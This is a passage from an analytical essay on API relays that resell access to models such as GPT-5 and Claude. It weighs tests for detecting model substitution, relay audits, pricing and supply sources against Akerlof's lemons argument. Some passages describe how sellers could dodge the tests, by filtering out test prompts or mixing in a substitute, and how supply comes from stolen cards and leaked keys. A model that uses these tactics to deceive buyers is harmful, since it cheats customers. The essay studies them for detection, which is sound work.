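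The test can use ordinary user questions as prompts, so the seller is unlikely to notice it. But it missed most substitutions of 8-bit quantised copies, and for two of the three models it did no better than chance. It also requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for GPT-5 or Claude. The test therefore suits resold Llama or DeepSeek better than most of the models relays advertise.

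### Log-probabilities

Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. These are more sensitive than text, because a small change to the weights alters them even when the words stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requests a single token of output and averages its log-probability. This method could detect a single step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It is a good way to notice that an endpoint has changed since last week, but it does not by itself show whether last week's model was the right one.

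To check a model's identity, the buyer also needs log-probabilities from a genuine copy. These vary with hardware and software, as Cai and colleagues found when they ran one model on different graphics chips. Many sellers do not provide log-probabilities at all. In March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, but Anthropic returned none, so a Claude customer could not make the comparison.

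### Error rates on endpoints of known identity

Nobody outside a relay knows for certain which model it runs, so researchers cannot use its endpoints to measure how often a test is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore built six endpoints, three that served the model they named and three that did not. They repeatedly ran both LLMmap and the distribution test by Gao and colleagues on all six.

| Named model | Substitute | LLMmap: honest flagged | LLMmap: substitutes missed | Distribution test: honest flagged | Distribution test: substitutes missed |
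|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 3% | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2% | 6% | 5% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Overall | | 3% | 5% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

LLMmap was right 96% of the time and the distribution test 88.33%. The researchers attribute the distribution test's misses to substitutes whose output resembles the named model's, such as a neighbouring version, but that can't explain all of them. The test missed GLM-4-9B, a small model from a different developer, almost as often as it missed the newer Gemini. Gao and colleagues caught every swap of that kind, though with other models and prompts.

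The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common substitution is. If 20 of 100 endpoints substitute another model, LLMmap would flag 19 of them at these rates, along with two or three of the 80 honest ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. The distribution test would flag about 16 of the 20 and four honest endpoints, and miss the other four substitutes. If two of the 100 substitute, LLMmap would flag about two substitutes and three honest endpoints, so most of its flags would be wrong.

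Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to run both tests and avoid any endpoint that fails either. If the two tests' errors are independent, this rule would miss fewer than 1% of substitutes but reject about 7.5% of honest endpoints. A buyer with several sellers to choose from can accept these false rejections, but they are harder on the honest sellers.

### Why the errors are larger in practice

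The trial covered only three substitutions. Cai and colleagues looked for harder cases and found several, including quantisation and mixing. A type of text classifier that can tell different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised copy. In mixing, a seller sends only some requests to the substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy, the distribution test flagged the endpoint about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an endpoint with no substitution.

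The NeurIPS version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" in its abstract. That is probably too pessimistic for resold GPT-5 or Claude. Much of the evidence concerns quantised copies of open-weight models, and a relay cannot quantise a model whose weights it does not have. To cheat, it has to send the request to a different model, which is usually easier to detect. The finding about mixing is more relevant, since any relay with two upstream channels can mix.

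False alarms are a bigger problem than the trial suggests. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under six configurations that an honest business might use, varying the system prompt, temperature and supplementary documents. Gao and colleagues' test caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged the honest endpoint in 29 of 30 trials. LLMmap caught 46 of the 60 and raised 19 false alarms.

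The criticism is fair for this market because a relay's customers cannot see its settings, although Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and Gao and colleagues designed their test for samples with matching settings. Long conversations cause a similar problem. *Contagious Fingerprints* reports that the distribution test rejected genuine models in 55% to 100% of repetitions when the reference answers came from fresh conversations.

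Some of these alarms are correct from the buyer's point of view. Genuine access includes the promised settings, and a customer who asked for the plain model may well object to a hidden system prompt. The test shows that something differs, but not whether the cause is the model, the settings or a missing space.

Sellers can also treat tests differently from ordinary traffic. According to *Contagious Fingerprints*, a simple filter could recognise 98% of test questions of several common kinds while mistaking only 1% of real requests for tests. A relay could then use the genuine model to answer tests and the substitute to answer other requests.

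### Tests from 2026

Newer methods deal with some of these weaknesses. Fang and colleagues propose one, KBF, that uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The model answers these questions consistently, though sometimes wrongly, while other models give different answers. Questions about common facts wouldn't work because every strong model answers them correctly, nor would questions about very obscure facts, which no model answers consistently.

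The tester asks the official endpoint to suggest numerical facts, then asks about each one several times under different settings and keeps those with stable answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, this left 681 questions. When the researchers asked the official endpoint these questions again, 4.3% of the answers had changed. The tester then asks the reseller the same questions and checks whether more of its answers differ from the official ones than this variation could explain.

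KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price class, and flagged none of 16 honest endpoints. It also made no errors in the trials with varied settings. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. In simulations with mixing, two rounds of questions detected a cheaper substitute 95% of the time once it handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes in the same price class, the share was 22% to 55%. The questions look like ordinary trivia. The filter in *Contagious Fingerprints* detected none of them at first, but detected 40% after seeing one example.

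Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a cheaper test based on models' odd preferences when asked to choose at random. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare how often each option comes up at the two endpoints. A strong preference for one number or colour makes a model quick to identify. In trials on four named models, each against 15 possible substitutes, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The reference takes 5,000 requests, which cost less than a dollar, and the tester can reuse it.

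Changed settings can still cause a false alarm, and a model's preferences can shift over a long conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* reports that the open-weight model Gemma, when asked for a random digit, chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but chose 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools a model chooses to call, such as a web search or a file editor, instead of what it writes. This suits coding agents, which many relay customers want Claude for. The test detected when one model was substituted for the other in all 630 pairs of models, but it also flagged 7% of honest endpoints that had an added system prompt.

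*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses mixing, in which a substitute model answers only some of the requests. Changed settings tend to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, whereas mixing leaves a few answers that are unusual for the named model at any temperature. The method looks for those few by scoring each answer with the named model itself. The trials used Qwen and Gemma, whose weights are public.

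### The right model, served badly

A reseller can pass an identity test and still return inaccurate answers. Gemini-2.5-flash had the correct fingerprint at all three services that Zhang and colleagues audited. But it scored only about 37% there on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, compared with 83.82% at Google's own endpoint.

The researchers suspect that the services had turned off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning. Such models write out intermediate steps before answering, and whoever buys the access pays for those tokens, so a seller that limits them saves money on every hard question. The same weights still produce the answer, so the model's style, its refusals and its answers about its origins hardly change. Most fingerprint questions also need no reasoning. Miao and colleagues' test turns reasoning off where it can, which makes the test cheap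 and consistent but unable to detect this saving.

Truncated context has a similar effect. A seller that drops the beginning of a long document pays for fewer input tokens, and test prompts are usually too short to reveal the omission. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) evaluates relays by the accuracy of their answers, and its test flagged every simulated mixture in which a weak model handled at least a quarter of requests. But the paper acknowledges that a closely related substitute can pass while handling a substantial share of traffic, and that the test cannot rule out changes to reasoning effort or instructions. A buyer who cares about hard problems or long documents has to test with them, and run the same tests at the official endpoint for comparison.

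At the other extreme, a different model that imitated the named one closely enough could pass any test that relies on outputs alone.

### Which buyers can check

The price of a test is no longer much of an obstacle. Miao and colleagues' audit of GPT-6 Sol costs 3.5 cents, about as much as three of the GPT-5 requests priced at the start. A trustworthy reference is harder to get. A developer in a supported country who uses a relay for the discount can open an official account, collect reference answers for less than a dollar and test the relay every day. This buyer can detect a complete swap cheaply, but doubts remain about mixing and settings.

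A captive buyer, who cannot reach the official endpoint, is much worse off. They must rely on reference answers that somebody else collected. These go out of date when the developer updates the model, and sellers can study them if they are public. Comparing two relays helps only a little. If their answers disagree, at least one relay differs from the official service, but the buyer does not know which. Even if the answers agree, both relays may be buying from the same account pool.

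How much a buyer can verify also depends on skill and purchase volume. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month can pay an engineer to run several tests and investigate any alarms. A student with a five-dollar balance is unlikely to bother, so the model's identity remains a credence quality for that student.

Even a buyer who can test the model has less assurance than one who takes a used car to a mechanic. The mechanic inspects the car that the buyer will drive home, whereas an identity test covers only the requests in the test, and the relay can send the next request to a different model.

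## What audits of resold endpoints found

Two research teams have bought access from relays and compared it with the official service. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints in late 2025, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. Fang and colleagues tested 28 in 2026 and flagged seven. A few of the failing endpoints appear to have run a more expensive model than the one the customer paid for. These are not lemons in Akerlof's sense, because a lemon has to be cheaper to supply than the good product.

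### Three services, eight models

Zhang and colleagues chose three of the 17 services they had traced through 187 research papers and labeled them A, E and H. All three were popular with researchers and open to the public, and all sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each service and put the same questions to the official endpoints. The eight did not include Claude, which many relay customers want for coding.

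The researchers tested all eight models three times on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and the GPQA science questions. They also tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat on 1,273 medical questions from MedQA and 571 legal questions from LegalBench. At service E, they bought only offers labelled as coming from the official source and skipped those that E marked as distilled or unstable, so the results for E describe its better stock.

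In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers defined a shadow API by only two features, indirect access and service in restricted regions, and counted two closed services instead of four. They also called A, E and H representative of the wider market, but in the latest version they claim only that the three occupy different points within it.

On AIME and GPQA, service E came within 2.64 percentage points of official accuracy on average, compared with 9.81 points for A and 6.46 for H. On the medical and legal questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16.96 points at A, 15.71 at E and 14.75 at H. Nearly all of that loss came from Gemini-2.5-flash, which fell to about 37% on MedQA. Excluding that model, the published answer counts give average losses of about 3 points at A, 1 at E and less than 1 at H.

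The researchers also sent disguised harmful requests and scored how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 at the official endpoint and about 0.67 at the three services, so the resold model looked safer than the real one. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 at OpenAI and 0.04 at service A. A safety study run through these services could have understated or overstated how harmful a model's answers were.

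### The eleven mismatches

The fingerprint tool, LLMmap, finds which of the 60 models in its database is closest to an endpoint and gives the distance between them, which is smaller when their answers are more alike. The table lists the 11 endpoints whose closest model was not the one being sold. For comparison, the fifth column gives the distance between the official endpoint and the stored signature of the model it serves.

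| Service | Model sold | Closest match | Distance | Official distance | Nature of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 20.9 | 13.1 | Small open-weight model |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 | Small open-weight model |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 | Small open-weight model |
| H | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 23.4 | 11.8 | Small open-weight model |
| A | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 | Version without reasoning |
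| H | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 22.7 | 17.0 | Version without reasoning |
| A | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 19.8 | 11.8 | Older release |
| A | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.0 | 17.5 | Newer and dearer |
| E | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 14.1 | 17.5 | Newer and dearer |
| H | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 | Larger and dearer |
| A | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 16.7 | 20.0 | Larger and dearer |

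Sorted by cost, the mismatches in Zhang and colleagues' table can be read as six clear downgrades, one older release and four matches to a newer or larger model. The paper does not report this breakdown.

List prices mostly support this count. The request used earlier, with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, costs 1.25 cents on GPT-5, about 0.1 cents on DeepSeek-Chat and 0.09 cents on GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues give no prices for the three small models, but the request would cost 0.02 cents at the price Fang and colleagues recorded for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size. A seller who made these swaps would save money on all four, and by far the most on GPT-5.

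DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat have the same list price per token, but DeepSeek-Chat costs less per answer because it doesn't spend tokens writing out its reasoning.

Some endpoints matched larger models that cost more than the ones advertised. The same request costs 0.06 cents on Gemini-2.0-flash and 0.31 cents on Gemini-2.5-flash, or 0.25 cents on GPT-5-mini and 1.25 cents on GPT-5. Service H charged 0.27 cents for GPT-5-mini, so it would have lost almost a cent per request if it had bought GPT-5 at list price.

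Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat service A's sale of Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash as a deception they call the "information premium", in which the seller swaps in a cheaper model. Their own price table lists Gemini-2.5-flash at about five times the price of Gemini-2.0-flash. Service A did charge 0.43 cents for this request, about seven times the list price for Gemini-2.0-flash. But it also sold Gemini-2.5-flash under its own name for 0.22 cents, so the customer could have asked for that model and paid about half as much. It seems more likely that a supplier had dropped the older model and redirected its traffic than that the swap was a deliberate deception.

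The distribution test by Gao and colleagues rejected all 11 endpoints on both AIME and GPQA, which supports the view that something was different at each of them. It also rejected, on at least one of the two benchmarks, seven of the 13 endpoints that had the right fingerprint. For several of those seven, the measured difference was 0.02 or less. Only six of the 24 endpoints passed every test, and five of those were at service E.

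Some of the 11 flags may still be false alarms. When Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 official endpoints, it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight flags. The rate was probably lower in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, where all eight official endpoints matched the models they claimed to serve. The most likely false alarms are the four matches to newer or larger models.

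### Scores that contradict the fingerprint

The model that services A and E sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, yet its AIME accuracy fell only moderately. A nine-billion-parameter chat model is unlikely to score that well, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large, solved about one of the 30 problems.

LLMmap can only match an endpoint to models in its database, and the two GLM matches are loose, with distances well above the official endpoint's 13.1. Zhang and colleagues' controlled trial showed that LLMmap usually detects when GLM-4-9B replaces GPT-5, but not that an endpoint matched to GLM-4-9B really runs that model. The substitute could be a stronger model that is missing from its database. The relay could also have sent short questions to a cheap model and hard ones to GPT-5.

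Service E may have been using GPT-5 with added instructions. The length of its AIME answers had a standard deviation of 3,920 tokens, close to the official model's 4,065. The official figure for DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason, is 308. GPT-5 with its usual reasoning is less plausible at service A, where the standard deviation was only 1,312 tokens.

The fingerprint match between service H's DeepSeek-Chat and Gemma-2-9B looks doubtful. On 94.34% of MedQA questions, the resold model and the official one were either both right or both wrong. At service A, where the fingerprint pointed to an older DeepSeek release, the figure was only 86.96%. It would be odd for an unrelated small model to agree with DeepSeek-Chat more often than an older DeepSeek release does.

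The evidence is strong for three of the six apparent downgrades. One is GPT-4o-mini at service H, which was closer to Qwen2.5-7B's stored signature than the official GPT-4o-mini was to its own. It also did worse at mathematics. The other two are the DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints at A and H. At A, the model lost 38.89 points on AIME, about the drop expected if it had stopped reasoning. In the remaining three cases, the customer may well have received something other than the advertised service, but the name of the substitute is probably wrong.

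The results for Gemini-2.5-pro at service A are puzzling in the opposite way. Its fingerprint was as close a match as the official endpoint's, and the distribution test found no difference on AIME. But its AIME accuracy was 40 points below the official endpoint's, a difference of 12 problems out of 30, which is too many to attribute to chance.

A limit on answer length would explain much of this. Short fingerprint answers would be unaffected, while long answers would begin as usual but be cut off before the solution. The resold endpoint's AIME answers varied less in length than those from Google's endpoint, with a standard deviation of 1,162 tokens against 3,054. But its GPQA answers varied more, which fits a simple limit less well.

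Something similar may explain why Gemini-2.5-flash's score fell to 37% on the medical questions. The researchers suspect reduced reasoning, among other possibilities. But DeepSeek-Chat scored 73% on the same questions without any reasoning, so a lack of reasoning alone is unlikely to explain so low a score.

The three services also scored within a point of one another, although their prices and operators differed. Sellers who decided separately how much to cheat would be unlikely to get such similar scores. More plausible explanations are a shared upstream supplier, a fault in translating requests between OpenAI's format and Google's, or something in the way the researchers called the services.

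### A second audit, with Claude in it

Fang and colleagues used KBF, their test based on obscure facts, to audit eleven relay platforms and published detailed results for 28 endpoints at six of them.

| Model sold | Endpoints flagged | Endpoints tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 3 |

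Two of the four Opus flags were close to the decision threshold, but others were far beyond it. At one platform, 47.9% of the answers sold as Opus and 43.8% of those sold as Sonnet differed from the reference, compared with 4.3% and 1.3% when the researchers asked the official models twice. In a separate comparison of four models, a different model's answers disagreed with the reference between 21% and 56% of the time, so the platform was probably selling another model as Claude. A second platform's lower rates, 19.7% for Opus and 13.4% for Sonnet, might instead indicate mixing models, a closely related model or altered settings.

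The concentration on Claude partly fits a profit motive, since Opus had the highest list price of the models tested. But a large price gap does not always lead to substitution. All six GPT-5.4 endpoints passed, even though GPT-5.4 costs far more than the small models that could replace it. Claude may also be harder for Chinese resellers to obtain because of Anthropic's identity checks and ownership rules.

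The fall in the failure rate from 46% to 25% between the two audits does not show that the market improved. The audits covered different platforms and models, and LLMmap raises more false alarms than Fang and colleagues' method.

### Whether price reveals quality

A linear regression estimates how much each of several properties contributes to an outcome while holding the others fixed. Zhang and colleagues used one to analyze the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at each of the 24 endpoints, and found that price did not predict it.

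| Property of the endpoint | Estimated effect on accuracy loss | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint distance | −0.39 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| Price as a multiple of the official price | −1.45 | 2.06 | 0.49 |
| Fingerprint names the wrong model | 0.22 | 7.25 | 0.98 |
| Model sold is a reasoning model | 10.09 | 7.54 | 0.20 |

The estimated accuracy loss is 1.45 points smaller for each increase in price equal to the official price. If price and accuracy loss were unrelated, an estimate at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.49). All four properties together explain 15% of the variation in accuracy loss (R-squared = 0.15).

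The researchers conclude that price is no guide to fidelity. But the same regression also finds almost no effect from having the wrong model, which does not show that substitution is harmless. The standard error is 7.25 points, so the regression could miss a large effect. When the researchers dropped the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints, the estimated loss from a mismatch rose from 0.22 to 7.7 points (p = 0.053), while price remained statistically insignificant.

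For price, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −5.7 to +2.9 points per multiple of the official price. Even that range is too narrow, because it depends on three unusual endpoints. Service A charged about seven times the official input price for Gemini-2.0-flash, and service E about five times for each of the two DeepSeek models. The other 21 endpoints charged between 0.29 and 1.09 times the official input price. The three unusual endpoints account for about 87% of the variation in price.

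The high prices may also be currency errors. Service E usually charged 0.71 times the official price. DeepSeek's official prices of $0.28 and $0.42 are about 2 and 3 yuan, and multiplying those yuan figures by 0.71 gives almost exactly the $1.43 and $2.14 recorded for service E. Somebody seems to have read yuan as dollars. Service A's price for Gemini-2.0-flash is also roughly the official dollar price converted to yuan. If the operators made the mistake in their billing systems, customers paid those prices. If the researchers made it when collecting the prices, the ratios are wrong.

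Without these three endpoints, the standard error would be roughly eight times as large, other things being equal. The data would then be compatible with a difference of ten points or more, in either direction, between a seller charging 0.71 times the official price and one charging 1.09 times. The 24 endpoints are also not independent, because Services E and H each applied one multiplier to all their GPT and Gemini models. The sample therefore contains little more than three sellers' pricing policies.

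Fang and colleagues made a better comparison by looking at different price tiers from the same seller. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both a cheap tier and a more expensive one. Opus failed at five of the seven platforms in the cheap tier and at one in the more expensive tier. Sonnet failed at two in the cheap tier and one in the more expensive tier. On average, about 16% of the cheap tier's answers differed from the reference, compared with 5% to 8% in the more expensive tier.

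Seven platforms is a small sample, but this is evidence that price sometimes carries information about quality. When a site sells the same model at two prices, buyers have some warning that the cheaper version may be worse. Such a market looks more like two pools with different average quality than Akerlof's single pool, although one in seven of the more expensive Opus endpoints still failed.

### Hosts of open-weight models

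Some companies download models whose developers have published the weights, run them on their own machines and sell access. Buyers know who these companies are, and the companies don't need to evade any regional ban, but their endpoints still often behave differently from the published models. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced different distributions of answers from the published weights. Those models and endpoints are now old, but a newer study found the same kind of discrepancy.

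Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash at six third-party hosts in August 2026. They asked each host to choose between two to four digits, sometimes with unequal odds, and repeated each of 12 such prompts 50 times. They then compared the frequencies with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek's own endpoint. If a host chooses option *i* with frequency *h* and the official endpoint does so with probability *r*, the deviation for one prompt is

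sum over all options of *h* × log(*h* ÷ *r*).

The deviation is zero when the host and the official endpoint choose each digit equally often. If the official endpoint chooses evenly between two digits and the host chooses 80 to 20, the deviation is 0.19. The researchers averaged it over the 12 prompts and corrected for chance. They also had each host's model attempt 89 command-line computing tasks from Terminal-Bench.

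| Endpoint | Average deviation | Tasks completed, of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 48 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 46 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 33 |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 53 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 38 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 52 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 45 |

All six hosts differed from DeepSeek's official endpoint by more than chance would explain, but larger differences did not reliably mean worse performance. Volcengine Ark and StreamLake completed more tasks than the official endpoint, and Aliyun, which differed most, completed only three fewer. On GPQA, all seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error.

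DeepInfra was the only host that declared an 8-bit compressed version of the model, and it deviated least of the six. Declared compression can evidently matter less than whatever the other hosts were doing. DigitalOcean completed the fewest tasks, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which may reflect slow service rather than a worse model.

Wu and colleagues work at Tencent, whose cloud business competes with several of these hosts, and they did not test Tencent's own service. They do not accuse any host of fraud, and their method could not support such an accusation.

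A relay's failure on a sensitive test is weak evidence of cheating if six identifiable companies all fail the same kind of test on a model they are free to run. This applies particularly to DeepSeek models, which account for four of the 11 mismatches in Zhang and colleagues' audit. A relay may buy DeepSeek from one of these companies, pass it on unaltered, and still fail a comparison with the official endpoint.

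### Substitution, compression, settings and faults

Audits measure inconsistency between platforms, which can have several causes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing gateways, lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for replacing a model on some or all requests. Akerlof's argument depends on whether the cause lowers the seller's costs and whether the seller knows about it.

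Substituting a cheaper model meets both conditions when the relay itself chooses the replacement. The best-supported example in Zhang and colleagues' audit is service H's substitution of Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o-mini. In Fang and colleagues' audit, it is the platform where nearly half of the answers sold as Claude differed from the official model's. If an upstream supplier made the swap, the supplier may keep the saving, and the relay may know no more than its customers.

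Compressing a model also saves money, but only a host that holds the weights can do it. Compression can therefore explain differences among open-weight hosts and at some resold DeepSeek endpoints, but not the GPT and Gemini results.

Changes to settings are harder to classify. Reduced reasoning saves the seller output tokens, while a different temperature or an added system prompt may save nothing. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported that resold endpoints returned less output than the official one, even where the model appeared genuine. At OpenAI's prices, GPT-5's answers to 1,273 questions were worth $14.84 from the official endpoint and $7.77 from service H, whose GPT-5 had the right fingerprint. The answers from services A and E were worth $5.70 and $5.35.

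A relay that charges by the token collects less for a shorter answer, so the shortfall becomes profit only if the relay bills for tokens it did not deliver. The researchers treat the shortfall as the seller's margin, but the comparison does not include the billing records needed to check for such overbilling.

Faults such as timeouts, truncated answers and badly translated requests hurt the buyer without lowering the seller's costs. They may even cost the seller money in refunds or retries. A seller with a faulty endpoint has no more reason than a competent one to stay in the market at a low price, so faults do not drive out good sellers the way cheap substitutes can. The uniform collapse of Gemini-2.5-flash, the most dramatic result in the audit, was probably a fault of this kind, which would make it one of the least relevant results to the lemons argument.

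### What one snapshot cannot show about exit

Akerlof's argument predicts a change over time, but neither relay audit measured one. If 11 of 24 endpoints fail in a given autumn, honest sellers may have left before then or started to cheat, or the failure rate may always have been about that high.

Zhang and colleagues' sample also leaves out the services that closed, whose honesty matters most here. Nobody else can easily find out what became of A, E and H, because the researchers concealed their names. They deliberately studied a single period, partly to avoid publicizing the trade further.

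At each of the three services in the audit, some models passed the fingerprint test and others failed. Three of the eight models matched at service A, six at E and four at H. Gemini-2.5-pro matched at all three. These sellers could apparently supply the named model in some cases and something else in others.

That pattern fits conversion better than exit. A relay operator who finds GPT-5 unprofitable can replace it with another model and keep selling genuine Gemini, without closing the relay or changing its name. But exit may also happen one model at a time, if a scrupulous seller stops offering GPT-5 instead of replacing it. Repeated audits would therefore also have to record which models each seller withdraws.

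## Whether genuine access costs the seller more, and why sellers leave

A reseller has a reason to close or to substitute another model only if the named model costs more to supply than the substitute. The worked example put the two costs at 0.6 and 0.05 of list price. Reporting from 2026 suggests that many relays pay far less than 0.6 for genuine access, and that some pay almost nothing.

### Where relays get access

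Bulk purchase is the most expensive of the common sources. An AI practitioner who goes by Coach Xiaoping says in *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an account of the trade by the Chinese technology outlet Tech星球, that developers sell wholesale to authorised agents, who add a margin and supply relays for less than the retail price. Resellers who buy on company discounts pay about 70% of list price. The agents' authorisation may not extend to Claude and GPT in mainland China. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, says in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report by the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), that neither has a lawful agency route there, however a seller packages it.

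Subscriptions are cheaper because a flat monthly fee costs less per answer when several customers share it. Tech星球 gives the example of 100 Claude Max accounts, each shared by 20 people who each pay $50 a month. The operator takes in $100,000 a month and keeps about 560,000 yuan, or roughly $80,000, which implies a cost of about $200 per account. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes relays that also split one $200 plan among customers and limit how many tokens each can use per hour.

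Free credit costs relays even less. Anthropic gives new accounts $5, and some developers let start-ups use their models free for months, so relays register accounts in bulk to collect these offers. Some employees of large companies resell their employer's cheap or unlimited access through their own relays.

Start-ups also sell credits they received but did not need. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, found such credits on sale at 30% to 80% below list price, and corresponded with a broker who offered an account that could spend $100,000 a day. A start-up whose credits are about to expire gains from any price above zero, so these credits can become very cheap. Some routing sites attribute their discounts to bulk purchasing. One of them takes 40% off every model, but Lenhard thinks only a developer's largest customers could get such terms and suspects that the site gets its supply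 in other ways.

The cheapest source of access is theft. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, some relays use leaked keys, and some operators reverse their card payments after using the service. Qian puts the cost of accounts bought with stolen cards at effectively zero, but says it is hard to verify how much of the supply they provide.

A stolen key gives access to the same Claude as a paid one, so a relay that forwards every request through stolen accounts can count as a premium provider even though its supply is illegal. Akerlof's argument concerns only whether a seller delivers the model it names, not whether it has the right to sell that model.

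### How low the prices go

In June 2026 Lenhard ranked 49 relays by their median discount from list price. The discount was 97.8% at the cheapest relay and 94.1% at the tenth cheapest. At 97.8% off, the GPT-5 request that costs 1.25 cents at OpenAI would cost less than 0.03 cents. The same request costs 0.09 cents with GPT-4o-mini, so a relay charging that little would lose money even if it secretly used GPT-4o-mini bought at list price. To avoid a loss, it would need either a very small model or access that costs it almost nothing.

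Chinese reporting gives similar figures. Tech星球 found a relay that sold a dollar's worth of official usage for 0.18 yuan, about 2.6% of list price at seven yuan to the dollar. The relay charged 36 yuan for 100 million tokens, and a supplier one level above it quoted 10 yuan for the same quantity. If the supplier's offer was for the same models, the relay paid less than 1% of list price.

Qian gives the usual price of a relay as one yuan per dollar of usage, about 14% of list price, but the services that Zhang and colleagues audited mostly charged between 71% and 109% of list for GPT models. A reseller with a 30% company discount would pay 70% of list, so it could supply GPT-5 honestly at 71% with almost nothing left over.

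The advertised discounts also overstate what customers save. *AI中转站的生死一梦* (脑极体, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that operators can record 10,000 tokens of use as 20,000 or 30,000. Tripling the count would turn a 97.8% discount into one of 93.4%, which is still too large for ordinary supply to explain. Relays that rotate accounts also lose the developer's cache, a stored copy of earlier text that makes repeated input much cheaper for direct customers. Relay customers pay the full rate for that input.

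An operator whom China Newsweek calls Mo Li offers the rule of thumb that access costing less than a tenth of the official price has basically come through illicit channels. The rule seems reasonable as a warning, because few of the sources above could supply access at that cost without breaking a law or a contract. But it is not a sharp test, because sharing subscriptions can also bring the cost below a tenth. Mo's own project shared one account among as many as several dozen people a day, which Mo considers lawful, so Mo has an interest in where the line is drawn. The rule also concerns where the access comes from and gives no direct evidence about which model answers.

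### The example with cheaper genuine access

In the worked example, buyers pay 0.2 + 0.8*q* when the genuine model answers a share *q* of requests. If a genuine answer costs the seller *c*, genuine sellers break even when

*q* = (*c* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

At a cost of 0.6, the required share is one half. The table shows the required share for other costs, with the substitute still costing 0.05.

| Source of genuine access | Cost, as a share of list price | Genuine share needed to break even | Saving from substitution |
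|---|---|---|---|
| Company discount of 30% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Start-up credits at 50% off | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Start-up credits at 80% off | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Access as cheap as the substitute | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen access at no cost | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

If genuine access costs the seller 0.05 per request, low prices never drive genuine sellers out. Even if buyers expect only substitutes and offer 0.20, a genuine seller makes 0.15 per request, the same as a substituter. Distrust still lowers profit, but it gives a genuine seller no more reason to leave than a substituter. If the access is stolen and costs nothing, substitution would cost the seller more than providing the real model.

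As genuine access gets cheaper, the exit version of the lemons problem stops being a danger well before the conversion version does. A seller whose genuine access costs 0.20 has no reason to leave at any level of distrust, but can still save 0.15 on each request by substituting. That saving disappears only when the cost of genuine access falls to 0.05.

Sellers with cheap access can also drive out the ones who pay for it, even if buyers can identify every model perfectly. An authorised reseller with a cost of 0.6 has to charge at least that much, while a relay with nearly free accounts can sell the same answers at 0.3 and make 0.25 on each. Buyers who care only about the model and the price would choose the relay, and the authorised reseller would have to leave the market.

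### Flat-rate plans and account bans

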